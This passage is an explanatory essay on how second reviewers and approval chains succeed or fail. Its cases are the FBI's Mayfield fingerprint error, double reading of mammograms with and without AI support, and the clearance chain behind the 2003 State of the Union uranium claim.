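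### Why a careful second reviewer may still agree

Suppose the first examiner is right 95% of the time and the second 80%, that their errors are unrelated, and that a match was as likely as not to begin with. The first declares a match. The second looks carefully and privately reads the prints as "no match". The odds that the prints do match are then

(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 4.75 to 1,

or about 83%. The second examiner should therefore still think that the first is probably right.

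The table shows what would happen with 100 matches declared by the first examiner.

| | First examiner right | First examiner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second privately agrees | 76 | 1 |
| Second privately disagrees | 19 | 4 |

If the second examiner reported every private disagreement, 19 of the 23 objections would be mistaken. An examiner who wants to be right as often as possible, or simply to avoid embarrassment, does better to sign all 100. But then the laboratory catches none of the five errors. The conditional miss rate is 1, as it was for the Revlon payment, even though here the second examiner privately noticed four of the errors. The signature also adds no information, because the examiner would have signed regardless of what they saw.

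At 83% certainty, the second examiner has reason to believe a match is correct but not to sign for it, because the FBI required complete certainty for an identification. A verifier who applied that standard to his own findings would confirm none of the 23 doubtful matches, and someone else could then examine them afresh. Deferring to the first examiner does harm when the verifier signs for the most likely answer and the court treats the signature as a separate finding.

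The result also depends on how accurate the first examiner is. If both examiners are right only 80% of the time and the second privately disagrees with the first, the chance of a match is 50%, and the second has no reason to defer. The Inspector General found that the FBI laboratory was overconfident in its examiners' skill, which would lead a verifier to defer too often.

In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how this reasoning can spread through a series of people, which they called an information cascade. Suppose every reviewer is right 80% of the time and can see the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. The first two both declare a match. A third whose own examination points to "no match" has two opinions against one and should still put the chance of a match at 80%, so the third signs too. The fourth knows that the third would have signed either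 way and learns nothing from that signature. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later reviewer, which means that ten signatures hold no more information than the first two.

With these figures, the first two reviewers are both wrong in 4% of cases, and everyone after them repeats the error. If the first two disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. A long chain ends up wrong about 6% of the time, however many people join it. If 11 reviewers worked separately and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

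### An experiment with visible answers

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt asked participants questions with two possible answers, such as which of two lines was longer or which building was baroque. In some groups, participants answered one after another and could see earlier members' choices, while in others they answered independently.

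The laboratory version had 30 questions, 25 of which most people got right on their own. Over eight sessions, the majority was right 179 times out of 200 in the independent groups and 160 times in the groups that could see earlier answers. The independent groups did better in seven sessions and tied in the other. In online groups of 100, people followed earlier answers more closely as more answers accumulated.

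In a mathematical model that Frey and van de Rijt also built, seeing earlier answers to such questions makes each person more likely to be right but the majority less likely to be right. The second examiner in the calculation above faces the same conflict, because deferring improves their own record but makes the second check useless. If influence is strong and 40% of people would get a question wrong alone, the group in the model can end up with almost everyone right or only 19% right, depending on the early answers.

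Independence didn't help with questions that most people got wrong alone. In the online groups of 100, the majority was right on 30% of these questions when people could see earlier answers and on 9% when they couldn't. The researchers suggest that a few early correct answers may have drawn attention to the right clues. The experiments included few questions this hard, and the smaller online groups didn't show this benefit.

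This matters in the Mayfield case because his print was unusually misleading. If most examiners working separately would have called it a match, a majority vote would also have been wrong. Nobody knows whether most would have, but the Spanish re-examination shows that experts could recognise the error without deferring to the FBI.

### Evidence for blind verification

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield case to test how much outside information sways fingerprint experts. They gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. The experts didn't recognise the prints and were told, falsely, that these were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. They were instructed to ignore this and judge only the prints, but three now said there was no match, one couldn't decide, and one still declared a match. The experiment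 was tiny, and news of a notorious mistake is a much stronger hint than a colleague's ordinary verdict. But the results show that experts can change their reading of the same prints because of what they hear about them.

A larger study by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gives a better idea of what blind verifiers could catch. In it, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match in only 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and no two made the same false match, so a second examiner working separately on the same pair would have caught every one. The examiners also wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches, and a second examiner would have caught most of those errors.

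This is encouraging, and consistent with Cymek's finding that inspectors who couldn't see each other's marks missed targets almost independently. But the examiners knew they were being tested, and they made very few false matches. The study provides little evidence about the rare pair of prints confusing enough to mislead most examiners.

After the Mayfield case, the FBI had other examiners repeat 16 earlier identifications from digital images without knowing the original conclusions. They confirmed all 16. This offers only limited reassurance, because even a true error rate of 17% would produce 16 correct results in a row about one time in 20. The laboratory had also picked these cases because it first blamed the Mayfield error on the quality of a digital image, an explanation the Inspector General rejected.

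By 2006 the laboratory was changing its verification procedures. An internal team proposed one blind verification for each report, in which the verifier would receive a decoy alongside the real prints. In up to 10% of these packages, none of the prints would match. The Inspector General supported blind checks but objected that the verifier would recognise the blind package and might check the other prints in the case less carefully. Mixing non-matches into all verifications would avoid this problem, because a verifier could never be sure that anyone had declared a match.

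Blind checks need decoy pairs of similar prints from different people, which are hard to find. An easy decoy shows only that the verifier is paying attention. The Inspector General also wanted examiners to record what they saw in the crime-scene print before studying the suspect's, and verifiers to document their work in full. These steps address the circular reasoning that misled Green, which hiding his verdict from Massey would not have done. But they take time, and the laboratory would need many more staff or fewer cases.

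To limit the extra work, an examiner searching a database could make a quick comparison first, then set a promising candidate aside and finish recording the crime-scene print. The Inspector General also suggested a second independent verification only when the identification rested entirely on one print found through a database search, as in Mayfield's case. Doctors who screen mammograms face a similar choice between blind and informed second readers.

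### When seeing the earlier answer does no harm

People working in sequence can do about as well as people working separately. *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration* (Mayer, Broß and Heck, 2023) describes three earlier online studies by Mayer and Heck. Participants worked in chains of four or six, answering general-knowledge questions or placing European cities on a map. Each person after the first saw the latest answer and could change it or keep it. The final answers were about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent answers, and sometimes more accurate.

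Mayer and colleagues attribute this to people leaving answers alone when they can't improve them. In three further experiments, people who knew more about the task changed answers more often and improved them more. They had more influence on the final answer, especially when they came late in the chain. Averaging gives a novice's guess the same weight as an expert's, but a novice in a chain can leave an expert's answer unchanged.

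This works only if people have some idea of how much they know and can recognise a better answer when they see one. Participants didn't know their place in the chain or how often others had already changed the answer, so they couldn't take a long list of approvals as proof that it was right. They could also make small corrections to an answer, such as moving Rome a little further south.

Massey, by contrast, knew that a respected laboratory had declared a match. He had no answer key, and he could only confirm the match or start a dispute. His signature also counted as a separate finding that the prints matched, whereas leaving a city where it is doesn't count as a separate finding that its location is right.

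Matching a simple average is also a fairly modest achievement. Mayer (2022), in *Expertise-Weighing of Judgments in Wisdom of Crowds*, shows that independent judgements about city locations become more accurate when a statistical model gives more weight to people who know more. Mayer also cites studies in which groups answered more accurately when people gave their own answers before discussing them. A fingerprint verifier could likewise record a conclusion before learning the first examiner's, then compare the reasons for both.

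## Double reading of mammograms, blind and informed

In European breast screening, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms. Each reader decides whether the woman can wait for her next routine screening or should be recalled for further tests. British programmes do this more than two million times a year. In the United States, one reader normally makes the decision.

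The readers often disagree, so programmes need a rule for reaching one decision. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer describes two common methods. In arbitration a third reader decides, and in consensus the two readers discuss the case. Some programmes instead recall every woman either reader wants to recall.

### Rules for combining two verdicts

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. Each reader finds 80% of the cancers and wrongly recalls 4% of the healthy women, and their mistakes are unrelated.

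| Rule | Cancers found, out of 100 | Healthy women recalled, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 80 | 396 |
| Recall if either reader objects | 96 | 776 |
| Recall only if both object | 64 | 16 |
| A third, equally good reader settles disagreements | 90 | 46 |

If either reader's objection is enough, the pair misses only 4 cancers, as the product rule predicts, but false alarms nearly double. If both must object, false alarms almost disappear, but the pair misses 36 cancers, compared with 20 for a single reader. Arbitration misses fewer cancers and produces fewer false alarms than a single reader. A maker-checker control works like the second row, because either person's objection stops the payment.

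Real readers often make the same mistakes, because a harmless shadow that worries one will often worry the other. In England, second readers who couldn't see the first verdict agreed with about 61% of the first readers' recalls. If the two readers' verdicts had been unrelated, the figure would have been only about 5%. Arbitration therefore removes fewer false alarms in practice than in the table.

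The arbitrator may not be independent either. In the Danish programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the arbitrator sees both earlier decisions and may have been the second reader of the same mammograms.

### What a second reader adds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in the southern Netherlands, where women were recalled if either reader flagged the mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.12 million examinations in England, where a third reader or a group settled disagreements.

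| | First reader's verdicts | Final decisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: cancers found | 616 | 698 | +13% |
| Netherlands: women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 | +21% |
| England: cancers found | 8,783 | 9,656 | +10% |
| England: women recalled | 58,863 | 45,768 | −22% |

Adding a second reader increased the number of cancers found by about a tenth in both countries. Recalls rose in the Netherlands and fell in England, as we would expect from the two rules. In the Netherlands, the second reader's extra recalls produced six or seven false alarms for every cancer found, compared with fewer than four for the first reader's recalls.

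A smaller Spanish study of 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms in a Breast Cancer Screening Programme*, found 148 cancers with double reading and 137 with single reading. The 8% gain was not statistically significant, but the study was probably too small to confirm a gain of that size.

These counts may overstate the benefit to patients. Of the invasive cancers that only the second Dutch reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some low-grade cancers would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment.

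The first readers in these studies also knew that a colleague would read the same images, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that the readers might have read differently without a second reader. The Dutch researchers knew of 866 cancers, including 162 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The first reader missed 250. To match the pair, a reader working alone would have had to find a third of those 250 by being more careful. That would be difficult, because some interval cancers were probably too small to see at screening or hadn't yet developed.

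The second Dutch reader caught only 82 of the 250 cancers that the first reader missed. That is a miss rate of 67%, compared with the first reader's 29% across all cancers. The readings were blind, so the gap must come mainly from cancers that are hard or impossible for anyone to see.

### Hiding the first verdict

The English data also show what happens when second readers know the first reader's verdict. The screening software could hide the verdict by displaying only the word "Entered". In the study by Cooper and colleagues, second readers did not see the verdict for 34% of the women.

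When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and 33.0% if informed. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, blinding made almost no difference to how often the second wanted a recall. Informed readers therefore seem to have copied some recalls but not the all-clears. One likely reason is that about 95% of women get an all-clear from the first reader, so the second reader already expects one and learns little from seeing it.

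When a second reader copies a mistaken recall, the two readers agree, so the case usually doesn't go to arbitration. This would explain why centres recalled more women when the second reader was informed (4.16%) than when the second reader was blinded (3.96%). Detection hardly differed, at 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women with informed second readers and 8.8 with blinded ones.

The study wasn't randomised, and centres that used blinding may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, though they had no earlier verdict to copy. But the recall rate was lower with blinding even in the six centres that used both methods.

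Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues that compared blind and informed second readers. In that study, an objection from either reader led to a recall. The Dutch team later asked a third reader to settle the disagreements, which shows what results arbitration might have produced from the same readings. In the table, sensitivity is the share of known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening finds.

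| | Blind second reader | Informed second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Either reader can recall: sensitivity | 83% | 76% |
| Either reader can recall: women recalled | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Third reader settles disagreements: sensitivity | 76% | 73% |
| Third reader settles disagreements: women recalled | 2.2% | 2.3% |

When either reader can order a recall, copying the first reader's decision affects the outcome only if that decision was an all-clear, in which case a cancer may be missed. Informed Dutch readers seem to have copied all-clears, unlike the English ones. If only one reader wanted a recall, the Dutch programme sent the woman straight to hospital, while the English one sent her images to a colleague, so Dutch readers may have been more hesitant to disagree. This explanation is only a guess, since the comparison is between different programmes.

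In north-east Scotland, the second reader starts without the first verdict but can choose to look at it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms read there. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. For four of the 11 readers, the level of agreement depended on whether they read first or second, which shouldn't happen if the readings are fully independent. The researchers couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first verdict. They found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers it detected, but many pairs had read too few mammograms for a reliable comparison.

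### AI as one of the readers

Because radiologists are scarce, software could take over part of the double reading. An earlier generation of software matched a second reader at finding cancers but raised more false alarms. In the British CADET II trial, summarised in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, one reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. The reader with software recalled 3.9% of women, and the two readers recalled 3.4%.

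*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes Sweden's MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of modern AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

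The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, both in their list of cases and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and the radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of the reading. They therefore looked for signs of cancer knowing the risk score but not which areas the software had marked. Hernström and colleagues don't say whether the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict.

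The researchers showed the score so that radiologists would look harder at images likely to contain cancer and be slower to recall women at low risk. This should reduce the low-prevalence effect, since a radiologist who knows a case is high-risk has more reason to expect cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier results and the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

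| | Two radiologists without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's requirement that AI-supported reading be no more than 20% worse. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is too confident, because the result doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

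Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening round, and some might never have caused trouble. Reassuringly, screening with AI didn't find more of the least aggressive in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. But the number of low-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100.

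For most women in the AI group, the software replaced the second radiologist. The trial doesn't show what a second radiologist would have added for these women, because no group had both AI and two radiologists for every examination. The radiologists didn't simply follow the software. Their instructions were to recall women with scores in the very highest range unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

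ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,600 women, kept the readers more separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists in that discussion could see the AI's findings.

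*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, found that one radiologist and AI together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. AI alone detected 2% fewer, with a range from 7% fewer to 4% more. These figures depended partly on people accepting the AI's flags. A later analysis, cited by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that AI flags carried less weight than radiologists' flags in the consensus discussions.

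In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study compared reading with and without AI. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, a gain of 14%, and recalls didn't change significantly. The gain in detection is close to what a second human reader added in the Netherlands and England, although the programmes differ too much for a precise comparison.

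Germany's PRAIM study covered 463,094 women in a screening programme that requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. PRAIM studied AI in routine practice and didn't randomise women, so some of the difference may have causes other than AI.

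The 2026 review also calculated an average for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using it because the three studies used AI differently. In MASAI, AI mostly replaced the second reader and directed the first. In ScreenTrustCAD it was added as a separate reader, and in AI-STREAM it assisted a reader who would otherwise have worked alone.

### Radiologists misled by wrong suggestions

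AI can also lead a reader to the wrong answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues of 27 radiologists. They placed mammograms in standard categories of suspicion after seeing a category that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, so the figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed.

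Experience protected readers more in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable either way.

Sossavi and colleagues tested whether a human second reader corrects a wrong first reading. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious areas, and one of four other radiologists then saw the marks and made the final decision. In half the cases, the second reader knew whether the marks came from AI or a person. The table combines the results for AI and human first readers.

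| First reader's result | Number of readings | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found it in 20 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | Dismissed it in 13 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Removed it in 193 |
| Correctly saw no cancer | 998 | Added a false alarm in 55 |

The second readers caught 38% of the cancers that the first had missed, but they also dismissed 13 that the first had found, so the number of missed cancers fell only from 52 to 45. Counting only the cancers they caught would have made the gain look nearly three times as large. False alarms fell more, from 394 to 256.

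AI had found all 13 of the dismissed cancers. Second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from AI, mainly by removing false alarms. They seem to have been more sceptical of AI in general, which did harm when the AI was right. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Second readers corrected more errors when they knew who had made the first reading.

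Some AI errors were also easier to recognise than others. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless lumps, which look more like cancer.

The unusually high share of cancers in the study probably made the readers more alert than in routine screening. They also lacked earlier mammograms for comparison. The second reader received the marks directly from the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether a further reviewer would catch an AI error that a radiologist had already accepted.

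### Why screening suits a second reader

Breast screening avoids several problems that weaken second checks elsewhere. The readers answer the same narrow question from the same images, and software can easily hide the first answer from the second reader. Disagreement is also routine. English readers disagreed about roughly 38,000 of the 1.12 million women, whereas the FBI fingerprint unit in the Mayfield case had gone years without a dispute. A reader who disagrees isn't accusing a colleague of an error, and a third person is usually available to decide.

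Programmes can also find out which reader was right. A biopsy usually shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries record the interval cancers that appear after an all-clear.

Programmes can use these records to check each reader's work as well as the pair's. The British guidance *Breast screening* says that data on individual readers are readily available, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* sets out an audit of the cancers that one reader found and the other missed. In laboratory experiments, people who shared a task checked more carefully if they expected individual feedback.

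Cancer is rare, which limits what such an audit can show. English readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At the rate in the study by Cooper and colleagues, 5,000 mammograms contain about 43 cancers that screening will find, and an average first reader misses about four of them. A reader who misses eight in one year may be careless or just unlucky. British readers therefore also take part in PERFORMS, an external scheme that tests them on mammograms with known answers.

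## Government clearance and the uranium claim in the 2003 State of the Union address

A clearance chain is the series of offices that must approve a document before the government issues it. Unlike the two radiologists who read a mammogram, these offices usually answer different questions. A lawyer looks at the law, for example, and an embassy looks at relations with its host country. In January 2003, after one such chain had cleared his speech, President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq's leader Saddam Hussein had recently tried to get "significant quantities of uranium" from Africa. Less than four months earlier, the CIA had persuaded the White House to drop a similar claim from another speech.

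### How a document gets cleared

The State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023) puts one office, the action office, in charge of each document. The department's *Correspondence Handbook* calls the person who writes the text the drafter. The action office decides which other offices must clear the document. An office with a "substantial interest" in the matter can agree or dissent, while an office with only a side interest gives advice. If the offices can't settle a dissent, the action office must send the document and the dissent to someone senior to both sides.

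An "ok" beside a clearing officer's name means the officer approved the document. "Info" doesn't count as clearance, since an officer can receive a copy without agreeing to its contents.

Suppose a desk officer drafts a memo asking the secretary of state to protest against a neighbouring country's seizure of 14 fishing boats. The legal office checks that the protest fits the fisheries treaty, the oceans bureau checks that it won't disrupt other negotiations, and the embassy suggests softer wording. The approver sees that all three have cleared the memo and signs it, although only the desk officer has checked whether there were 14 boats.

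The procedures make the originating office responsible for the accuracy of its correspondence, but don't require clearing offices to check the facts against the sources. They also don't require anyone to compare the document with what the department said a month earlier, or to clear it again after a late change.

The procedures set no general deadline and don't treat silence as consent. If an office is late, the action office can send the matter to a higher official without the late office's view. Silence then means the office gave no opinion, though a busy approver may well take it for agreement. Some organisations do treat silence as consent. NATO, for example, can adopt a text if no member objects by a set time. The State Department has had a similar rule for articles its employees write as private citizens. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2014), reviewers had 30 days, after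 which the employee could publish without an answer.

Under the State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (1977), which probably still applied in 2003, the complete file normally moved from one office to the next. Today the action office usually sends a copy to every clearing office electronically. This move from sequential towards parallel review makes clearance faster but makes it harder for offices to see each other's objections.

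### One claim in seven documents

The claim began with reports from a foreign intelligence service that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies included the reports in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim "highly dubious", but its dissent appeared about 60 pages from the passage on uranium. In the *Niger Conclusions* of its 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the Senate Intelligence Committee said the separation was accidental and partly caused by haste.

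White House and State Department staff considered using the claim again and again.

| Date | Document | Who reviewed the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2002 | Bush's speech to the United Nations | The CIA | Removed, according to the speechwriter |
| September 26 | Bush's remarks in the Rose Garden | The CIA, whose deputy director for intelligence called the national security adviser | Removed, according to the deputy director |
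| October 7 | Bush's speech in Cincinnati | CIA analysts, a coordinator and the CIA's director | Removed |
| December 19 | State Department fact sheet | The head of the CIA's weapons intelligence centre; the department's own intelligence bureau replied too late | Published |
| January 20, 2003 | Report to Congress | Nobody in the intelligence agencies | Published |
| January 28 | State of the Union address | The head of the CIA's weapons intelligence centre | Kept, with Britain as the source |
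| February 5 | Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations | Powell's staff and CIA analysts | Considered but never in a draft |

Each removal applied to only one document. Nobody kept a list of claims that the CIA had rejected, so a drafter could propose the same claim again and reach a different reviewer. With enough attempts, a doubtful claim will get past even a good review process. If each review has an 80% chance of removing the claim, and drafters try it in five documents, the chance that it gets into at least one is about 67%.

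Removing a single claim from the Cincinnati speech took a lot of work. On October 4, White House staff sent the CIA a draft that said Iraq had been caught trying to buy up to 500 tons of uranium oxide from Africa. The senior CIA official who coordinated the agency's comments called the relevant analysts together, and one of them doubted the claim. The official then faxed the White House a memo asking it to remove the sentence because the amount was in dispute and Niger might not be able to supply it.

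The White House staff took an objection to the claim as an objection to the number, so they changed "up to 500 metric tons" to "substantial amounts" and kept the rest. The coordinator noticed this in the next draft and alerted George Tenet, the CIA's director. Tenet telephoned Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and the White House removed the sentence. The CIA then faxed a second memo with more reasons for the removal, writing that the evidence was weak and that this was one of two issues on which the agency differed with British intelligence.

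Nobody coordinated the reviews of the December fact sheet. The head of the CIA's weapons intelligence centre cleared a draft that mentioned Niger, but separately advised the White House to change "Niger" to "Africa" in a speech on the same subject. The State Department office that wrote the fact sheet didn't know about this advice and assumed the two texts agreed. At 11:28 a.m. on December 19, it emailed the draft to the department's intelligence bureau without giving a deadline. An analyst there replied at 1:12 p.m., asking for the word "reported" and warning that the bureau considered the reporting dubious. By then the draft had gone to the press office, and nobody tried to get it back.

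### How the sentence reached the president

Bush's communications director, Dan Bartlett, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Dan Bartlett and Steve Hadley* (2003) that uranium appeared in the second draft of the State of the Union address, before anyone outside the speechwriting team had seen it. A later draft contained a series of statements that began "we know". White House staff thought sources would make these more convincing, so the speechwriters set out to give one for each.

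In late January, Robert Joseph of the National Security Council (NSC) staff discussed the sentence by phone with Alan Foley, who headed the CIA's weapons intelligence centre. They agreed to cite a British government dossier published in September 2002 rather than the classified American estimate, because the dossier was already public.

The earlier wording was true only if Iraq had sought uranium, but the new attribution also let a reviewer approve the sentence because Britain had reported the claim. In *Statement by George J. Tenet*, Tenet (2003) said that CIA officials eventually agreed the text was "factually correct" in this narrow sense, but that this should not have been the test for a presidential speech.

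The original question might not have stopped the sentence either. Foley and his Iraq nuclear analysts told the Senate committee that they still believed at the time that Iraq was probably seeking uranium. The October objection seems to have come from an analyst in a different CIA office, which covered the Middle East. The two nuclear analysts at the weapons centre who followed the issue said they had taken no part in that review. On the day of the Cincinnati speech, the CIA suggested wording for another White House paper that said Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. So whether the CIA objected could depend on which of its staff the White House reached.

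Tenet had a separate chance to stop the sentence. He received a paper copy of the speech at an NSC meeting on January 27 and gave it to an assistant to pass to the office of his deputy for intelligence. No one there remembered receiving it for review or knew whether anyone had been in charge of the CIA's comments. Tenet later testified that he never read the speech. The Senate committee concluded that he should have taken the time to check it himself.

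Hadley had received Tenet's October phone call and both memos, but didn't remember the dispute when the claim reappeared. He told reporters that staff were clearing close to 30 statements about Iraqi weapons in the address, and that a clearance process can't depend on what people recall from three and a half months earlier. He was right, and this is a good reason to keep a written list of rejected claims.

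The reviewers failed in different ways. Tenet didn't read the draft, Hadley forgot what he knew, and Foley considered the sentence but believed the claim behind it. A more careful reading by Foley would probably have changed nothing, as with the Revlon payment, but Tenet could have recognised the claim just by reading the draft.

### Where the accounts conflict

The controversy grew after March 2003, when the International Atomic Energy Agency found that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were forged. By July, officials were giving different accounts of who had approved the sentence.

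On July 11, Bush said that the intelligence services had cleared his speech (Fox News, 2015). His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told reporters that Tenet had signed off on the final text (The Washington Times, 2003). In his own statement that day, Tenet said only that the CIA had approved the address and that he was responsible for the agency's approval process. In a clearance chain, people can easily describe one official's approval as the agency's, and then as its director's.

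Tenet also said that CIA reviewers had raised concerns about the "fragmentary nature" of the intelligence with their NSC colleagues. But the Senate committee found that nobody at the CIA had told the NSC about doubts over its credibility while clearing the address. Foley and Joseph both said that their phone call was about protecting secret sources. Foley also remembered asking Joseph to remove "Niger" and "500 tons", but Joseph said that neither had been in any draft. Foley later found a draft in his files that supported Joseph, and accepted that he might have confused two conversations.

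Until the weekend before July 22, White House staff said nobody remembered the CIA expressing concern about the British reporting. Then the chief speechwriter, Michael Gerson, found the first October memo in his files, and the CIA found the second.

Accounts of the September speeches also conflict. In 2004, the White House counsel wrote to the Senate committee on Rice's behalf that the CIA had orally cleared the claim for both speeches. *The President's Claim that Iraq Sought Uranium from Niger* (Waxman, 2008) describes interviews in which witnesses contradicted this. John Gibson, an NSC speechwriter, said that Joseph had told him to take the claim out of the United Nations speech because the CIA wasn't comfortable with it. Jami Miscik, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, said that Rice's staff wouldn't remove the claim from the Rose Garden remarks, so she telephoned Rice, who agreed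 to drop it.

Henry Waxman was a Democratic committee chairman and a long-standing critic of the administration's case, and Rice didn't testify. But neither witness was an obvious opponent of the White House, and the claim is missing from both speeches. Gibson also acknowledged that a junior CIA employee might have suggested small wording changes. That could explain the disagreement, if the White House mistook the suggestions for approval.

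### The British view of the claim

A bad clearance process can still let through a true statement. In July 2004, Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons concluded that Bush's sentence was "well-founded". According to the review, several sources had indicated that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. The reviewers found this credible, partly because uranium made up almost three quarters of Niger's exports, but they didn't conclude that Iraq had bought any.

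HeraldNet's *Reports may vindicate claim* notes that the British have always said their intelligence didn't rest on the forged documents, so the forgeries don't settle whether the uranium claim was true. CIA analysts, however, told Tenet in June 2003 that without those documents they no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

Hadley defended the sentence as accurate but agreed it should have been cut. Bush's standard was that a speech should contain no intelligence the CIA director couldn't vouch for. Tenet, the director, had refused to vouch for this claim in October. The clearance failed by that standard, whether or not Iraqi officials went to Niger for uranium.

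### Who is to blame when many people take part

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He rejected two common answers to that question.

One way to assign responsibility is to blame whoever is at the top. This gives a clear answer, but leaders often don't know what their subordinates did, and the most senior people aren't always the most influential. Thompson also observed that taking full responsibility can become a ritual that does the leader little harm and ends the discussion. The other way is to blame everyone, or the organisation as a whole. This treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the decision through, and nobody in particular has to explain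 what they did.

Thompson instead judged officials individually. He held an official responsible if the outcome would not have happened without their act or omission, and if they did not act from excusable ignorance or under compulsion. The fact that someone else would have done the same does not excuse them. Ignorance excuses an official only if they couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, and senior officials may be at fault for tolerating an organisation that keeps producing the same kind of mistake.

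The table lists what people involved in the 2003 address knew.

| Official | Part in the address | What they had heard about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gerson | Oversaw the writing | Received the first October memo; said he had forgotten it |
| Joseph | Agreed the wording with the CIA | Passed on a CIA objection in September, according to Gibson; didn't recall seeing the October memos |
| Hadley | Had charge of checking the substance | Received both memos and Tenet's call |
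| Rice | Hadley's superior | The White House sent her the second memo; Miscik says she also phoned her in September |
| Foley | Agreed the wording for the CIA | Thought Iraq was probably seeking uranium |
| Tenet | Received a draft and didn't read it | Had asked Hadley to remove the claim in October |
| Bush | Gave the speech | Staff hadn't told him about the October removal |

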